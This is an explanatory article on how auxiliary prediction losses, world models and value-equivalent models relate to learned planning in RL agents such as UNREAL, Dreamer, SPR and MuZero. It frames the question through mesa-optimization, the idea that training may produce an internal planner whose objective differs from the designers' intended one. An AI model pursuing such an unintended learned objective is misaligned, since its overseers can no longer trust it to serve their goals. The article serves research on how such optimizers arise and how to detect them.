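# Auxiliary prediction tasks, world models and learned planning in reinforcement learning agents

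## Why a planner may need its parts before it is useful

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make decisions that earn reward. Many designers also train the program to predict something, such as the next reward, the next camera image, or how well it will be doing ten moves from now. This is called an auxiliary prediction task, and the term it adds to the training objective is called an auxiliary loss. The program need not use the predictions when it acts. Auxiliary losses tend to speed up learning, which is the main reason designers add them.

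Auxiliary prediction losses may also help a network learn to plan. A network that can predict what follows from its actions already has part of what a planner needs, and training might then develop the rest when reward alone would not have produced a planner. This matters for AI safety because a network that has learned to search for ways of meeting an objective may have learned a different objective from the one its designers intended.

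### Agents, rewards and gradients

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is whatever the agent acts on. At each step, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its current state to an action.

Much of the research on learned planning uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) used rewards of 10 for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and −0.01 for every step.

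Reward can come long after the action that earned it. The agent's target is therefore the return, the sum of all later rewards, with each one shrunk according to how far off it is:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17. The value function gives the return an agent can expect from a state onwards. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes value, which measures long-run performance, from reward, which measures immediate performance. In Sokoban, a push that traps a box in a corner reduces the immediate reward by only 0.01 but removes most of the return the agent could expect from the level.

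In current systems the policy and the value function are usually neural networks, whose outputs depend on many adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient descent is the usual way to set them. It calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the loss, a measure of error, and then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Policy-gradient methods take similar small steps to increase expected return. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that, for many common kinds of policy, these methods provably converge to a local optimum, where no small step improves the policy, though a much better policy may exist elsewhere.

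A model-based agent has a model of its environment, which predicts what an action will lead to. A model-free agent is trained without one, but it may still learn an implicit model in its weights.

### What a planner is made of

An agent plans when it compares candidate courses of action by their predicted consequences before acting. A reactive policy maps the situation straight to an action. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) require that a planning agent form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it does. They do not require an explicit world model, so their test also applies to model-free agents.

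A planner that meets those conditions needs five parts:

1. a representation of the current state, holding whatever the predictions depend on;
2. a transition model, which takes a state and an action and gives the next state;
3. a way to score outcomes, for instance a value function;
4. a source of candidate actions, since nobody can try everything;
5. a loop that runs candidates through the model, compares their scores and passes the result to the action.

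Monte Carlo tree search, the planning method in DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, has all five parts. It simulates a line of play from the current position, picking moves by a rule that favours promising branches and computing each new position from the rules of the game. When the line reaches a position the search has not visited before, a value network scores it. The search then passes that score back up the line, updating a running average for each move. After many such simulations, it plays the move it has tried most often. *Learning to Search with MCTSnets* (Guez, Weber and colleagues, 2018) replaced the hand-written rules for choosing, scoring, backing up and deciding with small trainable networks, but left the transition model unchanged.

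Most of a planner's parts don't help the agent on their own. In *Learning model-based planning from scratch*, Pascanu, Li and colleagues (2017) point out that a model can evaluate a plan but doesn't show how to construct one. Even a perfect transition model has no effect on behaviour if nothing uses it. A comparison loop that relies on a bad model makes behaviour worse, because it replaces passable reflexive choices with noisy ones. In *Thinker*, Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023) suggest that so few agents had learned to plan because an agent has to master searching, evaluating, summarizing and executing at the same time.

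### Mesa-optimizers and reachability

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the vocabulary for the safety side of this question in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer, and so is a network that runs a planning algorithm. When gradient descent produces such a network, gradient descent is the base optimizer and the network is a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below"), with an objective of its own that no programmer specified.

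The definition concerns the algorithm inside the system, so behaviour alone cannot show whether a system meets it. A bottle cap, for example, reliably keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. The definition is not limited to reinforcement learning. The lecture text *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) extends it to any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one that learns to predict the next word. However, a search procedure that the designer wrote into the system does not count, as one author of the paper by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues explained in a reply under its forum version.

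Training is likely to produce a mesa-optimizer only under two conditions. The first is that inner search improves performance, and Hubinger and colleagues argue that diverse tasks favour it. The second is reachability, or how easily the base optimizer can arrive at a given algorithm. Almost every training method in use is a form of local search, which improves a network by small changes and can miss an excellent algorithm if all the algorithms near it perform badly. Hubinger and colleagues write that a mesa-optimizer can appear only if there is a path to it through the space of algorithms along which performance rises more or less steadily. They suspect this condition is hard to meet for optimization algorithms in particular, because "it might require a significant portion of the algorithm to be present" before performance improves.

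If the comparison loop does not yet influence the action, a better transition model changes no action and earns no extra reward, so the reward gradient on the model's weights is zero. If the model is still noise, a stronger connection from the loop to the action lowers reward, so the gradient weakens the connection. This is called a coordination barrier because the parts raise reward only when they work together, and training therefore gives little or no signal for building any one of them. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also notes that learning the model and the planner jointly is a harder optimization problem, because the training signal for each is only as good as the other.

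The reachability passage is a conjecture. Hubinger and colleagues offered theoretical considerations and ran no experiments, and their use of "might" leaves unclear how much of the algorithm has to be there first. They also name network features that should make search easier to reach, including greater capacity and a memory that carries intermediate results from one step to the next.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

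Prediction losses, which the passage does not mention, offer a possible way around the barrier. A loss for predicting the next state trains a transition model directly, whether or not anything uses the model, and a loss for predicting later reward does the same for the scoring part. The hypothesis is that auxiliary losses build some of the parts in advance, so the agent has only a fairly small step left to learn from reward, which is to let already good predictions influence its actions. If that is right, the losses should help most on tasks where the parts are worthless separately, and little where half a planner already increases reward. No ordinary prediction loss trains the comparison loop itself, so even on this hypothesis the agent has to learn that part from reward.

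One rival account is that reward alone builds the parts together. In a strong example, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed a recurrent network that had learned Sokoban by model-free training. They found that some weights encode how each move changes a position, which amounts to a piece of a transition model. Other weights extend possible paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and where two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. They conclude that mesa-optimizers which act in an environment exist. The same activations hold the plan and work rather like a value function, so the network's parts are less separate than the list above suggests, and it is easier to imagine them developing gradually.

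Two features weaken this case. First, the network's layers form a grid that lines up with the puzzle's grid, a correspondence that Bush and colleagues also rely on in their study of the same architecture. Second, training on "reward alone" still involved some prediction, because the agent, like many model-free agents, learned to estimate its own value function. This is usually considered part of the main training objective rather than an auxiliary loss, but it directly trains a scorer.

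A second rival explanation is that the auxiliary losses do build the planner's parts, but search may be unable to use them. Search looks for the plan with the best predicted score, so it tends to find plans that the model overrates. *CriticJEPA* (2026) measured this on a simulated maze task by letting a planner refine its actions against a frozen learned model for up to 90 steps. The true error after executing the plan fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps, was 22.8 after 30, and rose to 23.4 after 90. The extra steps mostly improved the model's predicted score. A model can be good enough to rank a fixed set of plans but still be unsuitable for optimizing them, since misjudging every plan by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) states a related finding in its title, and auxiliary losses often train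 one-step fidelity.

However, the model isn't always to blame when a planner fails. In *When More Planning Hurts*, Chen (2026) tested planners that all used the same frozen model to push a block into place. In one scene, increasing the rounds of refinement from 4 to 12 cut the predicted cost from 19.7 to 10.3 but turned a success into a failure. This is thin evidence, because the outcome changed in only that one scene out of eight. A separate comparison on 16 scenes is more informative. Chen's own small learned planner solved 8 of them, while a larger learned controller released by others solved all 16 with the same model. The two differed in training as well as design, but the larger controller's success shows that the model was usable.

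Another possibility is that training favours reactive policies anyway. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and a reader of the forum version replied to Hubinger and colleagues that a large enough set of heuristics might be enough for any realistic task. An auxiliary loss would still raise such an agent's score by giving it a better description of its situation. Since the score would also rise if the agent had begun to plan, a higher score is not enough to distinguish this account from the hypothesis.

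### Three cases to keep apart

Research on "planning with a learned model" covers three quite different arrangements, and the coordination barrier stands in full only in one of them.

Some agents plan by running a search written by the designer over a model learned in training. MuZero, DeepMind's system for Go, chess and shogi, runs Monte Carlo tree search over a model that learned to predict values and never had to reproduce the board. Such a model is called value-equivalent. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines two models as equivalent if they yield the same value updates for a chosen set of policies and functions. Because the search is present from the start of training, every improvement in the model can immediately improve the agent's planning. Hubinger and colleagues say that hard-coding a search may also reduce the benefit of learning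 another one inside the network.

In the second, a learned search runs over a supplied model. MCTSnet, which uses the true simulator, belongs here. Thinker fits more loosely, because its model is learned from scratch alongside the agent, though a separate loss trains the model and the agent uses it as an external tool. Chung and colleagues let their agent try "imaginary" actions on the model for no reward, typically 19 before each real action. It solved 94.5% of Sokoban levels within 50 million frames, compared with 56.7% for the same learning algorithm without the Thinker wrapper. Rewarding the agent for finding good imagined outcomes as well made only a minimal difference to early learning. Reward was enough to teach the agent to use a model while a separate loss trained it, as the hypothesis requires. But the wrapper also kept a running summary of what each imagined action had led to,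 so the agent had much less to discover than a bare network would.

In the third case, training has to produce both the model and the search inside one network. The standard example is the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed. This is the case in which a mesa-optimizer could arise unintentionally, and the one the reachability argument is about.

### What each kind of evidence can show

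Theory can prove that a barrier exists, or that a loss produces a usable model, but only under assumptions that real networks may not meet. Ablations, which train the same agent with and without a loss, show whether the loss raises the score but seldom show why. Running a fixed search over a learned model tests whether the model is good enough for planning, but not whether training would produce the search.

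Researchers can tell whether a network plans only by studying its internals, and some methods give stronger evidence than others. A probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a network's activations, shows that the information is present. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a represented plan that predicts the network's actions about 50 steps ahead. To show that the network uses what it represents, researchers have to change the representation and check that the behaviour changes with it. The later dissection found that probes had also picked up channels that correlated with the plan only by chance. Edits guided by a probe for the agent's own movements redirected it 20.7% of the time, compared with 53.2% for edits to the channels that carry the plan. Findings like these concern networks that did learn to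 plan, and researchers can learn little from them about auxiliary losses without repeating the work on an otherwise identical network trained with those losses.

Small path-finding tasks allow the clearest test because the experimenter knows beforehand which parts are useless alone, but the experimenter has also built the barrier into the task. Language-model agents are much closer to the systems people use, but their pretraining already consists of prediction, so an experiment can measure only the added effect of further training in predicting the environment.

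## The main auxiliary losses and what each one trains

Most networks with auxiliary losses have one shared trunk and several heads. The trunk, or encoder, turns an observation into a list of numbers, the representation. One head reads the representation and outputs the policy or the values that the agent acts on. Each further head reads the same representation and makes a prediction. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the errors:

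L = L_main + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + …

The designer has to tune the weights λ by hand. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) warns that no theory guarantees that a given auxiliary task will help the main one.

The gradient of each prediction error flows back through that prediction's head into the encoder. The policy then receives better features, so a prediction can improve play even if the agent never uses it to choose actions. After training, the designer can usually delete the prediction heads without changing the agent's actions.

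If the policy doesn't take a prediction head's output as input, the auxiliary loss can contribute to a learned planner only through the weights the head shares with the policy. Training on reward can't use what is learned in the head's own weights, however accurate its predictions are. Which weights the auxiliary gradient reaches therefore matters as much as what the head predicts.

### Predicting rewards and controlling pixels

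In a widely copied design, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, added three losses to a model-free agent and named the result UNREAL. The underlying agent passes each video frame through a convolutional network, which detects local visual patterns, and then through an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries memory from step to step. The policy and value heads read the LSTM. The full loss is

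L_UNREAL = L_A3C + λ_VR L_VR + λ_PC Σ_c L_Q^(c) + λ_RP L_RP

where L_A3C is the ordinary loss for learning the policy and value function, and the other terms are for value replay, pixel control and reward prediction.

The reward predictor takes three consecutive frames and classifies the next reward as positive, negative or zero. Rewards are rare in the 3D mazes that Jaderberg and colleagues used, so they sampled the training examples so that half ended in a reward. This skewed sampling would bias a value function, but it does no harm here because the predictor is used only to shape the features. The predictor is a small separate network that bypasses the LSTM, so its gradient reaches only the convolutional layers. A planner could not use it to tell which of two moves is better, because it doesn't take an action as input.

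Pixel control gives the agent hundreds of extra goals. It divides the central 80×80 pixels of the image into a 20×20 grid of cells, and treats the average change in a cell's pixels since the last frame as a reward for that cell. A head then learns, for each cell and each action, how much discounted change would follow if the agent took that action and afterwards did whatever changed the cell most. The loss for cell c is

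L_Q^(c) = E[(R^(c) + γⁿ max_a′ Q^(c)(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q^(c)(s, a; θ))²]

Here R^(c) is the discounted pixel change over the next n steps, s′ is the state after those steps, and θ⁻ is an older copy of the weights θ. The bracketed term compares the head's current estimate with one made n steps later, using slightly more information.

Each of the 400 cells implies a policy, but the agent never follows these policies. Jaderberg and colleagues used them only to improve the representation. They give the example of a baby that wants to see as much red as possible. The baby has to learn to pick up red things, crawl towards them or cry until its parents fetch them. These skills serve many other goals, and the baby wouldn't need them just to reconstruct the redness of an image.

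Unlike reward prediction, pixel control trains the LSTM as well as the convolutional layers. This makes it more useful for planning, since the LSTM is the most plausible place for a learned search to run. But the pixel-control head learns only the total change to expect in each part of the image. It can represent that turning left will lead to a lot of change in the top corner without representing which state comes next, and a planner cannot chain these totals into a longer plan.

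Value replay trains the agent's existing value head again on stored experience. It is the only one of the three losses that directly trains something a planner could use as a scorer. UNREAL uses the value estimate as a baseline for training the policy, not for choosing actions.

### General value functions

A general value function predicts the discounted sum of any signal the designer can measure, not just reward, under any chosen policy. The Horde architecture introduced these functions as auxiliary tasks in 2011, but it gave each function its own weights, so the predictions could not improve a shared representation.

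Zheng, Veeriah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions*, describe a whole family of such predictions with a graph that they call a question network. Some nodes are measurable features of what just happened, and the rest are predictions. The edges out of a prediction node define its target:

yᵢ(t) = E[ Σ_j W_ij y_j(t+1) + Σ_k W_ik f_k(t+1) | A_t = aᵢ ]

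Prediction i should equal a weighted sum of features f and predictions y, all measured one step later and optionally conditioned on the agent taking action aᵢ now. A node with a single edge to the reward predicts the next reward, which is UNREAL's reward task. If the node also has an edge to itself with weight γ, it predicts the ordinary value function. With a constant 1 in place of the reward and γ set to 1, this node predicts how many steps remain in the episode.

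Nodes that depend on actions come closer to a world model. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with a 7×7 room and a touch feature that is 1 when a wall blocks the agent's move. One node might predict how many bumps the agent will feel if it goes right twice. A complete tree of such nodes predicts the bumps for every short plan, which is part of what a transition model would provide. But the number of predictions grows quickly with depth. With four possible moves, a tree four steps deep needs 256 predictions for its longest plans alone. The tree is also limited to the predictions its designer chose. A transition model outputs a state, which the agent can feed back into the model to predict any number of steps ahead.

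The agent learns these predictions by moving each one towards the values observed and predicted a step later. It updates an action-dependent prediction only when it has taken that action. The gradient flows through the prediction heads into the shared representation, but the agent doesn't use the heads to choose actions. Zheng and colleagues generated their prediction questions at random, and in one experiment they blocked the reward gradient from reaching the representation. An agent using features learned from the random questions alone still beat a standard agent.

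### Reconstructing and predicting observations

A reconstruction loss trains a decoder to reproduce the current image from the representation. It provides plenty of training signal even where there is no reward. However, Echchahed and Castro note that the network may use its capacity on irrelevant detail, especially when the things that matter take up only a few pixels.

Reconstructing the current observation doesn't require predicting what an action will do, so reconstruction trains only the representation. To train a transition model, the designer has to give the model the action and compare its output with what comes next.

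Dreamer, a family of agents that began with *Dream to Control* (2019), does both. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) sets out the components of the third version:

- a sequence model, h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), which carries memory forward and takes account of the last action;
- an encoder, q(z_t | h_t, x_t), which describes the present state using both the memory and the new image x_t;
- a dynamics predictor, p(z_t | h_t), which guesses that description without the image;
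- heads that predict the image, the reward r_t and whether the episode continues (c_t), all from h_t and z_t.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the paper that introduced this version, trains them together with the loss

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep

L_pred = −ln p(x_t | h_t, z_t) − ln p(r_t | h_t, z_t) − ln p(c_t | h_t, z_t)

The other two terms both measure the gap between the encoder's description and the dynamics predictor's guess, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. L_dyn trains the predictor to match the encoder's description, while L_rep trains the encoder to produce descriptions closer to the predictor's guess, which makes states easier to predict. L_rep has a small weight to limit how much detail the encoder discards because it is hard to predict. Training also ignores either term once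 it falls below a threshold. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) explains that this focuses training on the other terms.

The image term trains reconstruction rather than prediction, because the decoder reconstructs x_t from z_t, which the encoder produced after seeing x_t. L_dyn trains the agent to predict the next state in the representation, not in pixels. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced the second version, points out that the agent can therefore learn behaviour from predicted states without generating any images.

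Dreamer trains its policy on experience predicted by its world model. It starts from a remembered state, lets the policy choose actions, runs the dynamics predictor forward and trains the policy to earn more of the predicted reward. *Reinforcement Learning* classes this as background planning. When Dreamer acts in the real environment, it encodes the image, updates its memory and samples an action from the policy. It doesn't compare possible futures before acting, so the policy is reactive even though a world model helped to train it.

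Dreamer's policy reads h_t and z_t, so it has direct access to a state that prediction has shaped. However, the policy and value losses do not update the world model, so if a Dreamer agent learned to search when it acts, the search would have to form inside the policy network.

Much recent work removes the image decoder. *DreamerPro* (2021) was an early attempt, and *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares the standard Dreamer with two newer replacements. One of them, NE-Dreamer, comes from *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026). It predicts the encoder's output for the next frame from the history of states and actions, and its loss is

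L_wm = L_rew + L_cont + β_kl L_kl + β_ne L_NE

with L_NE in the place of the reconstruction term. The other, R2-Dreamer, matches the current state to the encoder's output for the current frame. Both avoid drawing pixels, but only the first adds pressure to predict. R2-Dreamer's new term is a cheaper form of reconstruction, and the agent still relies on the divergence term for its transition model.

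### Latent self-prediction and collapse

Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, applied the same idea to a model-free agent. Their method, SPR, extends a Q-learning agent, which estimates the value of each available action and picks the highest. Training works as follows:

1. The encoder turns the current frame into a representation z_t.
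2. A small transition model h predicts the next representation from z_t and the action the agent took. It then applies itself to its own output until it has predicted five steps ahead.
3. A second encoder, the target encoder, processes the five frames that actually followed.
4. Small extra layers map predictions and targets into a common space, and the loss rewards each prediction ŷ for pointing in the same direction as its target ỹ.

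L_SPR = − Σ_{k=1}^{K} cos(ŷ_{t+k}, ỹ_{t+k}),  with K = 5

The total loss is the Q-learning loss plus 2 × L_SPR. Both terms train the encoder. The SPR term also trains the transition model and most of the extra layers, while the Q-learning term also trains the layers that output action values.

The trained agent has a transition model that takes actions as input and predicts five steps ahead, but it doesn't use this model to choose actions. It encodes the frame and picks the action with the highest value. Schwarzer and colleagues left planning with the model to future work. Echchahed and Castro say that self-predictive methods normally discard the latent model after training.

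SPR is therefore a weaker test of the planning hypothesis than it first appears. Its loss trains one part of a planner, h, but the agent computes its action values without using h, so reward can't teach the agent to plan with it. SPR could help planning only through the encoder, which the loss trains to keep the information that predictions depend on.

Self-prediction also has a loophole. The basic form of the loss is

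‖P(Φ(x_t)) − Φ(x_{t+1})‖²

where Φ is the encoder and P the predictor. Suppose Φ outputs the same vector for every image. P then only has to output that vector too, and the error is zero, although the representation contains no information. Researchers call this collapse. As Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, point out, value learning also uses the network's own later output as a target, but each target there includes a real reward. Nothing outside the network anchors the self-prediction loss.

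If gradients flow through both the prediction and the target, training can lower the error either by improving the prediction or by changing the encoder so that the later frame's representation moves towards the prediction. The second makes it easy for the encoder to give all frames similar representations. A stop-gradient prevents this by treating the target as a constant, so that gradients flow only through the prediction.

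A stop-gradient works by changing the path that training takes, although the constant solution still has zero error. Tang and colleagues show why this helps in a simplified linear setting. If the predictor is always optimal for the current encoder, its remaining errors are uncorrelated with the current features. The encoder's update then has no component along those features, so it rotates them without shrinking or merging them. Real predictors are never quite optimal, but they are usually much smaller than the encoder and so can learn faster. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) also proves that a stop-gradient prevents collapse in linear models.

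A target network is a slower version of the same remedy. SPR's target encoder has its own weights, θ_m, which follow the main encoder's weights, θ_o, as a moving average:

θ_m ← τθ_m + (1 − τ)θ_o

With τ = 0.99, the target encoder moves 1% of the way towards the main encoder at each update. When Schwarzer and colleagues also randomly distorted the training images, τ = 0 worked best, which makes the target encoder an exact copy of the main encoder with a stop-gradient. When they also removed the stop-gradient, the median score fell from 0.415 to 0.278, on a scale where 1 is human performance. They suspect that reward also protects SPR from collapse, since an agent cannot estimate action values from a constant representation.

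Contrastive losses prevent collapse differently, by adding wrong answers. The network has to match a representation x to a related one, x⁺, among N unrelated ones:

L = −log [ exp(sim(x, x⁺)) / (exp(sim(x, x⁺)) + Σᵢ exp(sim(x, xᵢ⁻))) ]

If every representation were the same, the network could do no better than chance, and the loss would stay at log(N + 1). The choice of x⁺ determines what the loss trains. If x⁺ is a cropped copy of the same frame, the network learns to ignore cropping, which is unrelated to planning. If x⁺ is a later frame, and a transition model has to predict its representation from the actions in between, the loss also trains that model.

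In inverse dynamics, a head receives the representations before and after a step and predicts the action taken between them. This encourages the encoder to keep what the agent can control, such as its own position, and lets it drop what the agent can't, such as drifting clouds. It gives a planner a better state description but no way to predict an action's outcome.

### Models that only have to get values right

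All the losses for transition models so far compare a predicted observation or representation with a real one. A planner that chooses by value may not need that much. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* makes this precise with the Bellman operator, which describes a single step of lookahead. For a policy π and any function v that scores states,

T_π[v](s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

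where π chooses the action A and the model supplies the reward and the next state S′. Two models m and m̃ are value-equivalent, with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

Imagine an agent in a hallway with two doors. The left door leads to a room where the agent collects 1 and the episode ends. The right door leads to a room where it collects 10. Walking through a door pays nothing, and γ is 0.9. A faulty model describes the left door correctly but has the right door leading to the left room as well. The value of standing in the hallway is then:

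| Policy | Real environment | Faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Always go right | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |

For the policy "always go left", the two are value-equivalent whatever scores v assigns to the rooms, because the calculation never involves the right door. For "always go right", they disagree by a factor of ten. A planner has to compare the two doors, so it needs the value of going right, but an agent that always goes left never collects the experience that would correct the model.

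The set of functions also matters. If both rooms paid 1, the faulty model would give the right value for both policies despite predicting the wrong room, and planning with it would lose no reward. Averaging can also hide errors. A model that swaps the two doors gives the correct value, 4.95, for a policy that chooses a door by coin toss, but the wrong value for a policy that always chooses the same door.

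Adding policies or functions to the two sets can only rule models out, and with all policies and all functions only the true model remains. Smaller sets are useful because a small network cannot represent everything about the environment. Fitting the observed transitions as closely as possible can provably miss a model that the network could represent and that would have been exactly right for planning.

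Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, relax the requirement further. A model is proper value-equivalent if, for every policy in Π, its long-run value function matches the real one:

ṽ_π = v_π for every π in Π.

The model and the environment no longer have to agree on individual steps for arbitrary scoring functions. Many models can now qualify even when Π contains every policy, because a model can predict anything for parts of the state that never affect value, such as the background of an image. Grimm and colleagues give an example of such a model for a grid in which agents move only horizontally or vertically. The model contains many diagonal moves, but its errors balance out so that every policy has its correct value.

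A model that qualifies for all deterministic policies is sufficient for optimal planning, because the best policy in the model is also the best in the real environment. If even one policy is left out, this guarantee can fail, since that policy may be the best one, as in the hallway. The diagonal moves also show how a search for a world model inside a network can go wrong. A researcher who looked for the true next position might not find it, and might wrongly conclude that the agent had no model.

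### How MuZero learns a model for its search

MuZero shows what a loss of this kind looks like in practice. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions:

- the representation function turns past observations into an internal state, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t);
- the dynamics function takes an internal state and a possible action, and gives a reward and a new internal state, (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k−1}, a^k);
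- the prediction function gives a policy and a value for any internal state, (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k).

MuZero's tree search uses the policy p to guide which actions to try, g to predict where they lead and v to evaluate the result. The search runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

To train, MuZero takes a stored game, encodes the position at time t and applies g five times, using the actions that the agent really took. At each step it compares the three predictions with what happened:

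l_t(θ) = Σ_{k=0}^{K} [ l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(π_{t+k}, p^k) ] + c‖θ‖²,  with K = 5

The target u is the observed reward. The target z is the final result in a board game, or in Atari the rewards over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of the rewards after that. The target π is how often the search tried each move at that later position. The last term keeps the weights small. The gradient runs back through every step of the chain, so an error in the value predicted for five moves ahead changes both g and h.

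MuZero's internal state s^k can take any form that yields good predictions of rewards, values and policies, because no term in the loss compares s^k with anything. The loss has no reconstruction term to penalize failing to redraw the board, no state-prediction term to penalize losing track of where the pieces are, and no self-prediction term to penalize an internal state that differs from the one h would compute from the real position.

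The policy term comes closer than any other loss here to training the comparison loop. The search compares candidate moves, and the network learns to reproduce the search's conclusion in a single pass. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero still played Atari well when it chose moves from the policy network alone, and they suggest that the network had absorbed the benefits of search. The network may have learned to do some comparing internally, or it may have learned from the search to pick good moves without comparing them, and the result is consistent with both. Either way, the loss needs a working search to produce its targets, so it cannot explain how a search would arise where the designer provided none.

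MuZero's loss also covers fewer policies than the theory requires. Grimm and colleagues show that minimizing a simplified version of the loss, without the policy term, also reduces the proper value equivalence error, but only for the agent's current policy. The guarantee of optimal planning requires all deterministic policies. Training on the actions actually taken rules out the swapped doors as long as the agent sometimes tries each one, but it can't correct the model about a door the agent never opens. To cover more policies, Grimm and colleagues stored past policies and trained the model to predict their values too.

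A loss that is auxiliary in one agent can be essential in another. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) added reconstruction, contrastive and self-predictive losses to MuZero. They applied the last two to MuZero's own dynamics function, so the search could immediately use whatever that function learned from them. They also trained a Q-learning agent that had a model but no search, so the model could help only by improving the representation.

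### Which parts the losses leave out

Echchahed and Castro recommend auxiliary tasks mainly where rewards are sparse, and methods like SPR where memory or batch size is limited. Their criteria are faster learning and better generalization, and they don't consider whether a loss produces something a planner could use. In agents that do keep their models, such as Dreamer and MuZero, the designer specifies how the agent uses the model.

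The table sets each loss against the five parts of a planner. No loss earns a "yes" for the comparison loop.

| Loss | State representation | Transition model | Scoring | Candidate actions | Comparison loop | Predictor used when acting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward prediction (UNREAL) | Yes | No | Weakly; ignores the action | No | No | No |
| Pixel control (UNREAL) | Yes | Partly; totals only | For pixel change, not reward | No | No | No |
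| Value replay (UNREAL) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No; helps train the policy |
| General value functions | Yes | Partly; fixed questions only | If the signal is reward | No | No | No |
| Image reconstruction | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Dreamer's full model loss | Yes | Yes | Yes, for rewards | No | No | Encoder and memory only |
| Contrastive | Yes | If a model predicts later frames | No | No | No | Usually not |
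| Inverse dynamics | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Latent self-prediction (SPR) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| MuZero's reward and value terms | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, by a fixed search |
| MuZero's policy term | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No; copies a fixed search's results | Yes, by a fixed search |

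## What theory says about barriers and guarantees

An auxiliary loss can teach an agent a transition model long before the agent plans with it. Whether training on reward then teaches the agent to use the model depends on how good the model is, because planning with a bad model can be worse than not planning.

### How accurate a model has to be

Suppose a plan has five steps and works only if the agent predicts every step correctly. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole plan is right is the accuracy per step multiplied by itself five times:

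| Accuracy per step | Five steps all right | Ten steps all right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 1% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

Now suppose the agent's reactive policy already solves 40% of these tasks. The five-step planner does better only if its model predicts each step correctly more than 83% of the time. Improving the model from 60% to 80% quadruples the planner's success rate, but the agent would still do better to ignore the planner, so the improvement earns no reward.

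The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because most planners don't carry out a whole plan without checking new observations. *HaM-World* (2026) points out that a planner that replans from a real observation after every action only has to get the next action right each time, so it doesn't need accurate predictions 20 steps ahead.

It also treats all errors alike. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) added noise to a model that a planner used to look one, two or four steps ahead. Noise in features that didn't affect the decision did no harm at any depth, while noise in features that did affect it hurt more the further the planner looked. Among models learned from data, the one with the largest total error succeeded 70% of the time, and one with nearly the smallest succeeded 4% of the time. So the threshold applies to errors that change decisions, which an ordinary prediction loss doesn't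 measure separately.

### The standard bound on lost value

The simulation lemma is the standard result on how much a wrong model can distort an agent's estimates of value. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose the model's expected rewards are off by at most ε_R. Suppose also that its next-state probabilities are off by at most ε_T, adding up the absolute differences over all possible next states. Then for every policy π and every state s,

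|V_π(s) − V̂_π(s)| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

where V is the true value and V̂ the value according to the model. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter. Errors in predicted rewards count in proportion to the horizon, but errors in predicted transitions count in proportion to its square.

If a model puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next state, its ε_T is 0.02, because one state's probability is 0.01 too low and another's is 0.01 too high. With γ = 0.99, no policy can be worth more than 100, and the lemma's bound on the error in the model's estimate is 99. If the model misplaces 5% of the probability, the bound is 495, which is larger than any possible error.

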